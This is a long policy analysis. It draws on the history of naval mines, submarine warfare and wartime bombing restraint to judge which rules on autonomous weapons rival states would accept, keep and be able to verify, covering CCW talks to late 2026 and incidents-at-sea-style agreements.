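During the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, the two navies laid some 3,000 to 5,000 mines around Port Arthur, a Russian-held harbour in northern China. The mines' mooring chains corroded or wore through in winter storms, and the mines drifted into the shipping lanes. A navy memorandum enclosed with the U.S. Department of State's *The Secretary of State to the French Chargé d’Affaires* (1906) lists 19 ships that such mines destroyed off the Chinese coast by 1906, 12 of them from countries outside the war. In September 1905, a steamer hit a mine and sank in ten minutes, killing 16 people. An American naval squadron had taken the same course an hour earlier.

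The Secretary of State wanted mines to be under "reasonable control" in area and duration, which is close to the limits on autonomous weapons in the current CCW text. He also noted that nobody could establish who was responsible for any particular mine. The navy opposed a complete ban because mines protected American harbours cheaply. It also objected to a draft that let unanchored mines stay live for "a limited time", because states would disagree about what that meant.

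The convention of October 1907 replaced the phrase with a specific time limit. In the text published by the U.S. Department of State, an unanchored contact mine must become harmless at most one hour after the person who laid it ceases to control it. An anchored mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose. The one-hour limit also restricts the area a drifting mine can endanger, because in a steady current of two knots a mine drifts two nautical miles in an hour and 336 in a week.

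The hour also had a military purpose. It gave a fleeing warship enough time to escape by dropping mines in front of its pursuers, according to Chatham House's *International Law Applicable to Naval Mines* (2014). Attempts to set stronger limits failed. Britain proposed abolishing floating mines and restricting anchored ones. China, which said that hundreds of its fishermen and sailors had died, supported the proposal, The Press reported in *THE PEACE CONFERENCE* (1907). Britain had the strongest navy and the most to lose from a cheap weapon that could sink a battleship. Most other states would not give up such an effective weapon on the open sea, according to a legal commentary cited in Letts's *Naval mines* (2017).

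The compromise had large gaps:

- It banned mines off an enemy's coast only if their "sole object" was to intercept commercial shipping, so a navy could say that it was also hoping to hit a warship. France and Germany did not accept even this article without reservation, according to the Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl's *Convention relative to the laying of automatic submarine contact mines*).
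- States had to announce dangerous areas only "as soon as military exigencies permit".
- States that did not yet own mines of the required design had to convert their stocks "as soon as possible", with no deadline.
- The convention applied only if every belligerent was a party. Russia had not ratified it, as the Naval Submarine League, an American association, points out, so it did not formally bind anyone when the First World War began.

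### Mines in the First World War

Within days of war breaking out in August 1914, Britain accused Germany of scattering contact mines in the open North Sea. A British memorandum to Washington, reproduced in *papers relating to maritime danger zones*, added that the Admiralty considered itself free to do the same in self-defence, an example of destructive reciprocity. According to *MINES AND HUMANITY*, a London correspondent's report, a British minister told the House of Lords that the German mining was contrary to the spirit of the convention. He may have appealed to its spirit because its wording was so weak.

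According to the same report, Britain had laid no mines by the middle of September because it had the most shipping and would have suffered most from them. Britain was therefore complying with the rule out of self-interest. It began laying mines that autumn, once its interests had changed, and in 1918 British and American ships laid about 70,000 between Orkney and Norway. These were anchored, so the one-hour limit did not apply. Levie (1972) argues in *Mine Warfare and International Law* that the mining campaigns of both world wars amply showed how little the 1907 conference had achieved.

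Even so, no neutral country seems to have entered the First World War mainly because of mines. A mine leaves room for doubt about who laid it and whether it drifted from where it was laid, which may make retaliation harder to justify.

The doubt does not always prevent retaliation. In April 1988, a moored contact mine damaged an American frigate in the Persian Gulf, an incident that later figured in the Oil Platforms case. Four days after the explosion, American forces destroyed two Iranian oil platforms and sank or crippled several Iranian vessels, although the two countries were not at war. This is one of the few clear cases of an automatic weapon setting off a clash between states. The one-hour limit would not have prevented the clash, because the mine was anchored. Timely notice of the minefield might have prevented it, but whoever laid the minefield gave none.

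### Submarines and American entry into the war

Under the traditional rules, a warship could stop and search a merchant ship. In some circumstances it could sink the ship, but only after bringing the crew and passengers to safety. Submarines followed these rules at first. In October 1914 a German submarine stopped and searched the steamer Glitra before sinking it. But a submarine has no room for a ship's crew, and it is slow and fragile on the surface. A submarine that surfaced to follow the rules also gave up its main advantage, concealment.

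On 4 February 1915 Germany declared the waters around Britain a war zone and said it would destroy enemy merchant ships there, though it would not always be able to warn them. The United States answered that without a proper blockade, a belligerent could only visit and search neutral ships. In the same note, reproduced in Teaching American History's *Strict Accountability* (1915), it warned Germany of the consequences if American ships or lives were lost.

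Washington then tried to arrange a bargain between Britain and Germany. Under a draft published by the U.S. Department of State, neither side would lay floating mines, anchored mines would only defend harbours, and submarines would not attack merchant ships. British merchant ships would stop flying neutral flags, and Britain would let food reach German civilians. Germany accepted some of these terms, provided that Britain also let in raw materials and disarmed its merchant ships. The Spectator (1915) described this as asking Britain to give up the advantages of its naval supremacy. The British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, decided that the German answer did not need a substantive reply (Wairarapa Daily Times' *UNITED STATES AND THE BLOCKADE* (1915)).

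In May 1915 a German submarine sank the liner Lusitania. About 1,200 people died, 128 of them American. In March 1916 another submarine torpedoed the French ferry Sussex, which its commander had taken for a minelayer. President Wilson threatened to break off relations with Germany. On 4 May Germany promised that its submarines would not sink merchant ships without warning them and saving the lives of those aboard, unless a ship tried to escape or resisted. Wilson accepted the promise but rejected Germany's added condition that Washington make Britain respect international law too.

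The pledge lasted about nine months. In December 1916 the head of the German naval staff, Henning von Holtzendorff, calculated that unrestricted attacks would sink 600,000 tons of shipping a month and force Britain to make peace within five months, before American troops could affect the war. Germany resumed them on 1 February 1917. The United States broke off relations two days later and declared war on 6 April, after submarines had sunk several American ships. Monthly losses passed 600,000 tons that spring, but Britain kept fighting.

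This is the strongest case for the third-state mechanism. A rule protected neutral lives, one side broke it, and a great power joined the war. The introduction to *German Declaration of Naval Blockade of Britain, 4 February 1915* (1915) says that Germany's return to the policy in 1917 led to American entry. There were other causes, including the Zimmermann telegram, which secretly offered Mexico an alliance with Germany, and close American trade with the Allies. But it seems unlikely that Wilson would have asked Congress for war that April if Germany had kept its pledge.

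This episode is much weaker evidence that the rule restrained anyone. Germany made its pledge in response to an American threat and dropped it once its leaders believed they could win before the threat took effect. By then Germany had more than a hundred front-line submarines, roughly twice as many as a year earlier. It gave up the least by keeping the pledge when it had too few submarines to defeat Britain anyway. German leaders also escalated deliberately, since they expected war with the United States and accepted it.

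### Neutral states that stayed out

Harm to neutrals is not enough by itself to bring them into a war. By that measure, Norway had stronger grounds than the United States to join the First World War, but it stayed neutral. Its leaders had trusted the neutral rights agreed in 1907, and 1914-1918-Online, an encyclopedia of the war, reports that a couple of months of fighting proved them wrong.

| Neutral state | Losses | What its government did |
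|---|---|---|
| China, 1904–07 | Hundreds of fishermen and sailors, by its own account | Stayed neutral and supported limits on mines |
| Italy, 1914 | Several fishing boats, reportedly to Austrian mines | Protested; joined the war in 1915, mainly to gain territory |
| Norway, 1914–17 | 586 ships and 625 lives by June 1917 | Stayed neutral, but let Britain control its merchant fleet |
| United States, 1915–17 | 128 lives on the Lusitania, and others later | Threatened Germany, then declared war |

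Norway lost several times as many people as the United States did before April 1917, but it was small and depended on imports. *Norway* (Haug, 2016) describes how the country became a "neutral ally" of Britain, which it helped through trade agreements without declaring war. The third-state mechanism therefore seems to depend less on how many neutral citizens die than on whether their government can fight and has other reasons to do so.

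In 1936 Britain, Germany and other naval powers confirmed that submarines had to obey the same rules as surface ships. On 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war, a German submarine sank the liner Athenia without warning. More than 110 people died, 28 of them American. Hitler had ordered his submarines to follow the rules, and the commander said he had mistaken the liner for an armed ship. Germany denied responsibility and falsified the submarine's log. The British government took the sinking as a sign that unrestricted submarine warfare had begun, while the United States stayed out of the war for two more years.

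The United States then abandoned the rule. Within hours of the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the navy ordered unrestricted air and submarine warfare against Japan. The United States had gone to war in 1917 over this practice, but by now it had a large submarine fleet and no longer had neutral rights to defend.

### London and Berlin in 1940

Mistakes also weakened restraint in the air. No treaty dealt specifically with aerial bombing. When war broke out in September 1939, President Roosevelt asked the belligerents not to bomb civilians in unfortified cities, and Britain, France and Germany agreed on condition that their opponents did the same. Germany bombed Warsaw that month, but Britain and Germany largely spared each other's cities until the following May.

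On 10 May 1940 German aircraft bombed the German city of Freiburg by mistake, killing 57 people. The German government blamed the Allies and threatened reprisals. Four days later German bombers destroyed the centre of Rotterdam, and the British cabinet allowed attacks on industry in the Ruhr. On the night of 24 August, German crews apparently looking for oil tanks and aircraft factories outside London bombed the city itself, although Hitler had forbidden attacks on it without his permission. British bombers attacked Berlin the next night and returned several times. On 4 September Hitler promised in a speech to wipe out British cities, and the mass raids on London began three days later.

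The accident probably brought forward a change that was already under way, although the sequence looks like accidental escalation followed by retaliation. Bombs had fallen on London's outskirts earlier in August, and Churchill wanted to hit Berlin. German air commanders also had a reason to attack London, because they believed the RAF would have to send up its last fighters to defend it.

The case still shows the weakness of a limit that depends on reciprocity. Suppose that each side has a 2 per cent chance of breaking a rule by accident in any month, and that any breach ends the restraint of both. Restraint then survives for a year with a probability of 0.98²⁴, or about 62 per cent. If both governments overlook four accidents in five, the figure rises to about 91 per cent. Cutting the accident rate to a fifth has exactly the same effect. Testing and human control could therefore support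 a humanitarian rule by preventing mistakes, even if governments were no more forgiving than in 1940. (The numbers are invented, and real governments are more likely to overlook an accident early in a war than after months of losses.)

### Why restraint held or failed

In *Cooperation under Fire* (1995), the political scientist Jeffrey Legro compared how far Britain and Germany held back from submarine attacks on merchant ships, the bombing of civilians and the use of poison gas in the Second World War. Using government and military records, he tested whether military advantage, the strength of the international rules or the culture of the armed forces best explained what each country did. He defined culture as a service's prewar beliefs about how to fight, which shaped its doctrine, training and equipment.

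Legro found that culture explained the pattern best. The German submarine arm had prepared for a war on trade and pressed for fewer restrictions. The Royal Navy thought of submarines mainly as a weapon against warships and kept to the rules for longer. The RAF had built its identity around long-range bombing and wanted to use it, while the Luftwaffe's doctrine gave more weight to supporting the army. Neither country's soldiers were keen on gas, and neither side used it on the battlefield. When Churchill asked for plans to use gas in 1944, his military advisers argued against it.

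The strength of a rule was a poor guide to how long it would hold. The 1936 submarine rule was precise and Germany had accepted it, yet it began to fail on the first day, while the much vaguer promises on bombing lasted for months. Legro's evidence comes from one war and two countries, so it cannot show how often culture prevails elsewhere. But he identified each service's beliefs from the years before the war, which weakens the objection that culture merely follows from wartime needs.

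In *Order within Anarchy* (2014), the political scientist James Morrow studies compliance with the laws of war statistically. He collected data on wars between states from the Boxer Rebellion of 1900 to the Gulf War of 1991, and graded each state's compliance towards each opponent on a scale from full to none. The data cover areas of law including aerial bombing, chemical weapons, prisoners, civilians and conduct at sea.

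Each side's compliance tended to match its opponent's, especially when both had ratified the relevant treaty. Morrow argues that this is because a treaty sets out what each side can expect and which acts deserve a response. Democracies complied better once they had ratified, while ratification alone made little difference to other states. Compliance was best on chemical weapons, whose use governments can control from the top, and worst on the treatment of civilians, where individual soldiers can break the rules against orders.

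Morrow's finding supports a rule on autonomous weapons if both opponents ratify it. But his data measure compliance rather than escalation. Two states may also behave alike because their war is bitter rather than because each is responding to the other, and states tend to ratify rules they already intend to follow. Statistical controls can reduce these problems but cannot show how the same war would have gone without the treaty.

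Autonomous weapons also do not fit neatly into his distinction. Governments control the software centrally, as they control gas, so an opponent may assume that any wrong attack was policy. But a software fault can cause such an attack without orders, just as individual soldiers can commit crimes without them. A government that blames a rogue officer can put him on trial, but if it blames its software, it has to persuade an opponent who may never see the code.

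### Whether the rules did the work

Armed forces often kept a rule when it put them at little disadvantage. Britain laid no mines while mines would mainly have sunk British ships, and Germany restricted submarine attacks while it had too few submarines to win. Both countries abandoned their restraint when their interests changed. Counting only the months of compliance would therefore overstate the rules' effect, because much of the compliance came from self-interest.

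Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, reach a similar judgement from a wider set of cases, ranging from ancient prohibitions to modern treaties. They consider a weapon's military value the most important influence on whether states want to limit it, and write that fear of enemy reprisal, rather than international disapproval, restrains armed forces in wartime. They argue that states tried to keep the early limits on submarines and bombing but found them too hard to follow because of how the weapons worked in practice. A rule that requires human approval for attacks by long-range drones could fail in the same way when an enemy jams the communication links.

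Some cases look more favorable to rules. Scharre and Lamberth count the ban on permanently blinding lasers as a success, and Project Ploughshares notes that states agreed on it before anyone had used the weapon in war. But such lasers had little military value, so the ban's success doesn't show that a rule can restrain armed forces when they badly want a weapon.

Project Ploughshares also argues that negotiating a humanitarian rule can itself lower the value armed forces place on a weapon, as happened with landmines and cluster munitions. If so, a treaty could change the military culture that Legro considers decisive, though this would take years and not happen during a crisis. The change may not last, however. Finland, Poland and the Baltic states left the landmine treaty after Russia's invasion of Ukraine because they wanted to be able to use landmines again.

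The historical record may still understate what the rules achieved, because archives do not record the disputes that the rules prevented. For example, a captain in 1916 may have followed the rules and so avoided a quarrel over the death of an American passenger.

### What carries over to autonomous weapons

The user of a contact mine or an autonomous weapon releases it without knowing exactly what it will hit, and this shared feature is the one that matters most in the 1907 convention. The one-hour rule dealt with it through the weapon's design, so the rule did not depend on a sailor making a good decision in a crisis. An opponent could also recover a mine and examine its mechanism. The exact figure left less to argue about than the CCW's call for limits that suit the context. Scharre and Lamberth also find that clear and simple limits last better than ambiguous ones.

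The convention quickly became outdated because it covers only mines that explode on contact. Chatham House explains that mines that react to a ship's magnetic field, sound or pressure fall outside the treaty, although general humanitarian law still governs them. Germany used magnetic mines against British shipping from the first months of the Second World War. The CCW definition depends on what a weapon can do rather than on its trigger, so it should not become outdated as quickly.

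Mines differ from most autonomous weapons in ways that limit the parallel. They wait for targets instead of searching for them, and two minefields cannot fire at each other, so their history provides no evidence about machine-speed interaction. An inspector can open a captured mine, but an autonomous weapon's software may change after it is inspected. A navy in 1907 could also give up long-lived drifting mines without losing much capability, because torpedoes could serve most of the same purposes, as the American navy pointed out. A state that relies on fast autonomous drones may have no such substitute.

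Nearly all these cases also took place in wars that had already begun, so they provide little evidence about whether a crisis becomes a war. The 1988 clash in the Gulf is an exception, and a warning about the mines would have been the useful measure there. Agreements aimed at preventing incidents address the risk of a crisis becoming a war more explicitly than humanitarian rules do.

The third-state mechanism applies more readily to autonomous weapons. Suppose Arden releases munitions to attack Belmar's supply ships, and the software mistakes a powerful neutral country's freighter for one of the targets. The neutral government would face much the same choice as Wilson did over the Sussex, which its attacker had also misidentified. Limiting where and for how long the munitions may search would make this mistake less likely. But Arden's leaders could drop those limits if they decided, as Germany's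 did in 1917, that sinking all shipping was worth making another enemy.

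## Whether the states that matter would accept and keep such rules

The states most likely to fight each other would first have to accept a rule on autonomous weapons, and even then it could fail as Germany's submarine pledge did. The evidence on whether they would accept one is mainly votes, diplomatic statements and opinion polls. These are weak guides to conduct in war, because a government may vote for a rule it would break under pressure, or against one its navy already follows.

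### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW states held their five-yearly review conference in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. They had to decide what to do with the elements that the expert group had adopted in September. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a rule book, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Human Rights Watch and its partners wanted a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. The United States instead offered five years of discussion on optional guidelines, KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026) reported.

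Russia used procedural objections to hold up the talks. On the opening day it blocked the agenda by objecting to the role of observers, including the European Union and civil society groups, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into 'procedural impasse'*. IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* reported that no other state backed Russia on this. Later objections forced the conference to cancel some formal meetings, according to The News International's *'Killer robots'*.

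The delegates agreed on a text on 21 November. The expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument and will recommend in 2028 whether it should be binding, Anews reported. Some delegations rejected the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Clubic's *La Russie bloque à Genève la voie à un traité* attributes the objection to Russia.

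Anews describes the new mandate as covering the application of humanitarian law to autonomous weapons "alongside other possible measures". A delegate who wanted to discuss hotlines or rules for encounters at sea would have to raise them as "other possible measures".

Any of the 128 parties can block a decision. At the previous review conference, Russia, the United States, India and Israel were mainly responsible for blocking negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021), which counted 40 countries in favour of new law. By November 2026, support for binding rules had grown to around 100 countries, but the United States, Russia and Israel still opposed them, Reuters reported in The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*.

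### What the votes reveal about compliance

In October 2026 the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which handles disarmament, voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, to call for negotiations on autonomous weapons, Agence France-Presse reported in The Straits Times. The ICRC also cites 163 supporters, according to Anews. Assembly resolutions are not binding, and a state can vote for negotiations without wanting a treaty. That helps explain why 163 states backed the resolution but only about 100 backed binding rules in Geneva. Another reason is that many UN members do not belong to the CCW.

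| State or group | Votes in the First Committee | Position in Geneva, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Against in 2023 and 2026 | Opposed binding rules and delayed the talks |
| United States | Neither against nor abstaining in 2023; against in 2026 | Offered five years of work on optional guidelines |
| Israel | Abstained in 2023; against in 2026 | Opposed binding rules |
| China | Abstained in 2023 and 2026 | Left its position unclear |
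| India | Against in 2023; not among the five opponents in 2026 | Sided with the opponents, according to Clubic |
| Ukraine | Not among the opponents in either year | In neither camp in news agency reports |
| Around 100 states | Mostly in favour | Wanted binding rules |

The 2023 positions come from CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons*, and the United Nations also records that vote as 164 to 5. The overall totals have changed little since. In 2025 the committee voted 156 to 5, with eight abstentions (Stop Killer Robots, *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*), and the full Assembly then voted 164 to 6, with seven abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, 2025).

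The American position changed a good deal within three years. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* describes a 2025 security strategy that promised American dominance in autonomous weapons, followed in January 2026 by a Pentagon memo on speeding up military AI. A rival deciding how to arm a ship that will serve for thirty years can't rely on a policy that may change after the next election. A ratified treaty would be harder to reverse, but states can also leave treaties, as Finland and Poland did with the landmine treaty.

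China's stance on new rules is one of "carefully cultivated ambiguity", according to Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations. In 2021 Human Rights Watch listed China among the supporters of new law, but "on use only". A ban on use alone would let China build and store as many autonomous weapons as it liked. This matters for escalation because an opponent would have to plan for their use.

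Ukraine has strong reasons to avoid limits on autonomous weapons. Russian jamming cuts the links to its drones, and Ukraine has fewer soldiers than Russia. According to Clubic, President Zelensky says drones and ground robots have taken a Russian position without infantry. A government in that situation would probably keep using weapons that worked, even if it had agreed in peacetime not to.

A state that opposes a treaty may still use its weapons carefully. The American directive on testing and unintended engagements is stricter in places than the elements the United States was reluctant to turn into law. But the two leading powers have also become wary of voluntary principles. At a 2026 summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, only 35 of 85 countries signed a non-binding statement on human control and risk assessment, and the United States and China declined, according to BTW Media. Fear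 of legal obligations cannot fully explain their refusal. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said there that governments face a "prisoner's dilemma", in which each would gain from common restraint but fears that if it holds back, a less scrupulous enemy would take advantage (Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI*).

### Why software autonomy is hard to verify

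The dilemma would be easier to escape if each side could check what the other was doing. Inspectors under nuclear treaties count missiles, launchers and bombers, which take years to build and are hard to hide. A remotely operated drone with a camera and an onboard computer may already have all the hardware it needs to attack by itself, and its owner can change whether it waits for approval by loading different software.

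Suppose Arden owns 1,000 drones and has secretly loaded 50 of them with software that lets them attack without human approval. Inspectors who examine 50 drones at random have a better than 90 per cent chance of finding at least one with that software. If Arden gets an hour's warning and restores the permitted software, the inspectors will find none. More inspections wouldn't help much, since Arden could do the same each time.

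Reading the code would show Belmar how Arden's weapons recognise targets, and therefore how to deceive them. Inspectors could record a digital fingerprint of the approved program and check later that the same program was installed, but they would have to rely on the weapon's hardware to report the installed program accurately. If the software learned from data, inspectors could not reliably predict from its code how it would behave in a new situation. Even if the two governments agreed on the facts, they might disagree on the law, because the CCW definition depends on how specifically personnel chose the target.

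Belmar could try to infer the settings from the guns' behaviour. A gun that returns fire within half a second is clearly firing automatically, but Belmar would learn this only after the gun had fired. If the gun took thirty seconds, there might be an officer beside it or a delay in its program.

Altmann and Sauer's "glass boxes" would help only after an attack, but states can check compliance with some limits beforehand. An opponent can often estimate how long a drone can fly, how many drones a ship carries and where the ship is. A rule that kept armed uncrewed vessels out of a particular strait would be much easier to check than one that required a person to approve their attacks, even if the approval rule did more to prevent mistakes.

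States sometimes sign agreements they can't verify. The 1972 convention against biological weapons has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union joined it and then ran a large secret weapons programme. Most other members appear to have complied, but few of them badly wanted biological weapons, whereas armed forces do want autonomous weapons.

### Who complies

The effect of a rule requiring human approval depends on which states follow it. In an invented crisis between Arden and Belmar, based on the earlier model, a false alarm leads to an exchange of fire every time if neither state has a human reviewer, 30 per cent of the time if one does and 9 per cent of the time if both do.

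The possibility of a deliberate attack adds to this risk. Suppose the chance of one is 2 per cent when both sides are fast, or when both are slow and each knows that the other is. If only Arden complies and Belmar knows this, the chance rises to 5 per cent, because Arden's slower defences tempt Belmar to attack and make Arden afraid to wait. If both comply but neither can tell whether the other has, each fears that it alone has slowed down, and the chance is 4 per cent. The table gives the total risk of war for two chances of a false alarm during the crisis.

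| Who complies | Risk of war if a false alarm has a 10% chance | Risk of war if a false alarm has a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Neither rival, only outside states | 12% | 3% |
| Arden only, and Belmar knows | 8% | 5.3% |
| Both, and each can tell | 2.9% | 2.1% |
| Both, but neither can tell | 4.9% | 4.1% |

**Both rivals comply.** This is the safest case in both columns, provided each side can tell that the other is complying. When false alarms are rare, a treaty that both sides obey but neither can check is worse than none, because the extra fear adds more risk than preventing accidents removes. This result depends on how much the treaty slows the defences. A rule that exempted fire at incoming munitions would keep the risk of a deliberate attack close to 2 per cent throughout, and the treaty would then help even without verification.

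**Only one complies.** Arden lowers the risk of war by complying alone if false alarms are common, but raises it if they are rare. Brekelmans's comparison to a prisoner's dilemma only partly fits. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by breaking the rule whatever the other does. In the right-hand column, Arden would rather comply if it knew that Belmar was complying, but a lack of assurance keeps it from doing so. The comparison fits better if a government expects to gain from attacking a slower opponent, a possibility the table ignores.

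If a state secretly requires a captain's approval for every shot, its rivals don't learn that its defences are slower, so they have no new reason to attack. A public treaty would reveal the delay. States that already restrain themselves may therefore prefer not to say so publicly, and votes in Geneva would understate their number.

India and Pakistan could face this problem. In 2021 Human Rights Watch listed Pakistan among the countries that wanted new law on autonomous weapons, while India helped to block it. If states adopted a treaty without India, Pakistan would have to decide whether to accept limits that India had not. Neither country has joined the landmine treaty, which suggests that Pakistan would refuse.

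**Only states outside the rivalry comply.** This is the most likely result if supporters give up on consensus. Some already want a process outside the CCW, and Human Rights Watch points to the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions, which states adopted through independent processes. The General Assembly could be another forum. A treaty among a hundred willing states would not directly affect a crisis between two states that had not joined.

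A treaty on autonomous weapons might still have some influence over time on states that don't join it. The United States never joined the landmine treaty, but in 2014 it decided to stop using anti-personnel mines outside the Korean peninsula. The next administration reversed that decision in 2020, and its successor restored it in 2022, so the pressure was real but not very strong. Treaty members could also refuse to sell autonomous weapons or their parts, which might keep these weapons out of smaller rivalries. Such a refusal would matter much less to the United States, Russia or China, which can build their own.

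### The dispute over framing

Sauer argues that moral objections produce the political will for a treaty, whereas worries about escalation do not. Polls give this view some support. In an Ipsos survey for the Stop Killer Robots campaign, published in February 2021, 62 per cent of respondents across 28 countries opposed using lethal autonomous weapons in war, and 21 per cent were in favour. About two thirds of those opposed said that machines should not be allowed to kill. The UN secretary-general and the ICRC speak of a "moral red line", and nearly all the growth in support for a treaty since 2021 has been framed in those terms.

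The survey is more than five years old and predates Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Respondents also had nothing to lose by objecting. In *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (2016), Horowitz found that Americans supported autonomous weapons more when they read that other countries were developing them. Public opposition may therefore weaken just when a government is deciding whether to keep a rule.

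Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who supports a ban, calls the campaign's early focus on accidental targeting a strategic mistake. The argument that machines can't tell a soldier from a farmer becomes weaker as the software improves, and a government can answer it by promising better software. Greater accuracy doesn't reduce the dangers that come from speed, large numbers of weapons or deliberate attacks on sensitive targets such as early-warning radars, which a highly accurate munition would be very good at finding.

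Christian Ruhl's 2022 report for Founders Pledge, which advises donors, departs further from the campaign's approach. Ruhl is mainly concerned with catastrophic war and prefers confidence-building measures among key powers to a broad treaty. The vote count in Geneva supports his focus on those powers, and so does the table of cases, since nothing changes in a crisis until at least one of the rivals acts differently.

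But arguing from strategy instead of morality has not persuaded the key powers either. The UN General Assembly's 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons already listed "miscalculations" and the escalation of conflicts among its concerns, according to Stop Killer Robots. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reported that both countries opposed two First Committee texts that year with a more strategic theme. One, on military AI and international security, passed by 166 votes to 5. The other, on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems, passed by 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions.

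These votes suggest that the choice of argument matters less than Sauer or his critics think. Both powers may dislike being told how to arm themselves by a majority of states that have no such weapons, whatever reasons the majority gives. In that case, a private agreement between two navies might succeed even if a resolution on the same subject fails.

### Agreements aimed directly at escalation

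The model for such an agreement is the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972. Their warships had been following each other closely, cutting across each other's paths and practising attacks at short range. In May 1967 an American destroyer scraped against Soviet warships on two successive days in the Sea of Japan.

It required ships to follow the ordinary rules for avoiding collisions and stay clear of each other's formations. Crews could no longer simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at passing ships. Each side gave notice of dangerous exercises on the high seas, usually three to five days ahead. Officers passed complaints through naval attachés and met every year to review them.

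The agreement did not limit anyone's weapons, so the navies gave up little. It also needed no inspectors, because a captain could see whether a Soviet destroyer was pointing its guns at him. The political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones called it a "quiet success" for arms control in 1985, and serious incidents did become rarer. Relations between the superpowers were also improving when they signed it, so it is hard to say how much of the decline was due to the agreement. It also did not prevent every collision. In February 1988, Soviet ships bumped two American warships in waters that the Soviet Union claimed.

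The record with China is less encouraging. The United States and China agreed on rules for safe encounters at sea and in the air in 2014 and 2015, yet the Pentagon said in 2023 that it had recorded more than 180 risky intercepts by Chinese aircraft in two years. Conduct rules work when both sides want to avoid close encounters, but China may see such encounters as a useful way to push American aircraft out.

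Horowitz and Scharre proposed a version for autonomous systems in *AI and International Stability* (2021), a report for CNAS. States would agree on how uncrewed ships and aircraft should behave near each other, mark the systems that operate autonomously, and declare some areas off limits to them. Arden might announce, for example, that its uncrewed boats will turn away from any vessel that comes within a mile and will never aim a weapon at one in peacetime. Belmar could watch how the boats behaved and wouldn't need to see their software. If a boat broke the rule, the navies would have an agreed channel for complaints.

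Notification would help with the inadvertent version of the frigate story. If Belmar had told Arden that it relied on its drones for warning of an attack, Arden's admirals might not have ordered the gun to shoot them down. But this would also have told Arden which drones to destroy first in a war, so governments are likely to be selective about what they disclose. CNAS's later exercise suggested that states may drop such measures in a full crisis. Hotlines also don't help if nobody uses them, as India's two-day delay over its stray missile showed.

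Statements on human control of nuclear weapons are much narrower. The United States, Britain and France committed in 2022 to keeping people involved in all actions critical to a decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control of that decision. Russia has made no similar commitment with the United States or China.

A state can evidently keep a person in charge of its own nuclear arsenal and still object to other countries discussing the matter, so its vote at the UN may reveal little about such a commitment. France had made the 2022 promise, but the United Nations lists it among nine opponents in what appears to be the full Assembly's vote on AI in nuclear command. The measure passed with 118 votes in favour.

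| Measure | What it covers | Cost to the armed forces | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972 | Dangerous behaviour by ships and aircraft on the high seas | Low: no limits on weapons | Fewer serious incidents, though relations also improved |
| Conduct and notification rules for autonomous systems | Encounters between uncrewed forces, mostly in peacetime | Low to moderate: some loss of secrecy and freedom to manoeuvre | One exercise, and analogy with 1972 |
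| Statements on human control of nuclear weapons | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Very low: leaders want to keep that decision anyway | None from a crisis; nobody can check |
| Treaty requiring human control of autonomous weapons | Attacks by autonomous weapons, mostly in war | High where speed or jamming matters | Indirect |

Rivals accept these measures because they have to give up little they want, but that also limits what the measures can achieve. A promise to keep people in charge of nuclear launches does nothing about autonomous boats that threaten missile submarines, although that threat may be what puts a president under pressure to launch. The 1972 agreement has the best record of the four, and it covers the kind of encounter in which Arden's gun destroyed the drone.

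### Whether the two approaches compete

A milder measure competes with a treaty when a government offers it as a substitute. In 2021 the United States suggested spending two years on a code of conduct, which would have delayed a treaty, as its 2026 offer would have. Human Rights Watch has criticised voluntary measures because they could open the way to widespread use of autonomous weapons. Diplomats and donors also have limited time and money, which is part of Ruhl's case for directing them at the key powers.

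The measures support one another fairly well. A navy can promise that its uncrewed boats will keep their distance only if it knows how they will behave, and that requires the testing and limits on self-modification that humanitarian negotiators have been discussing. Opponents can observe whether a state follows a conduct agreement, but not whether it follows a rule about software. If Arden's boats have kept their distance from Belmar's ships for several years, Belmar has some grounds for trusting Arden's other assurances, although a state planning a surprise attack would also behave well until it attacked.

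A treaty and direct agreements between military powers suit different groups of states. Around a hundred governments want a treaty, but most of them do not operate the forces that could start a war between major powers. The few states that do have been more willing to deal with each other directly. Neither group needs to wait for the other. Two navies could agree on rules for their uncrewed vessels while the expert group works on its instrument, provided nobody treats the navies' agreement as a reason to stop that work.

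The order might even be the reverse of the one campaigners have in mind. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that their ships should stop aiming guns at one another, and they did not have to trust each other's intentions to do so. If Arden and Belmar began with a similar agreement, Belmar's attaché would already have a number to call and a reason to expect an answer an hour after the loss of the drone.
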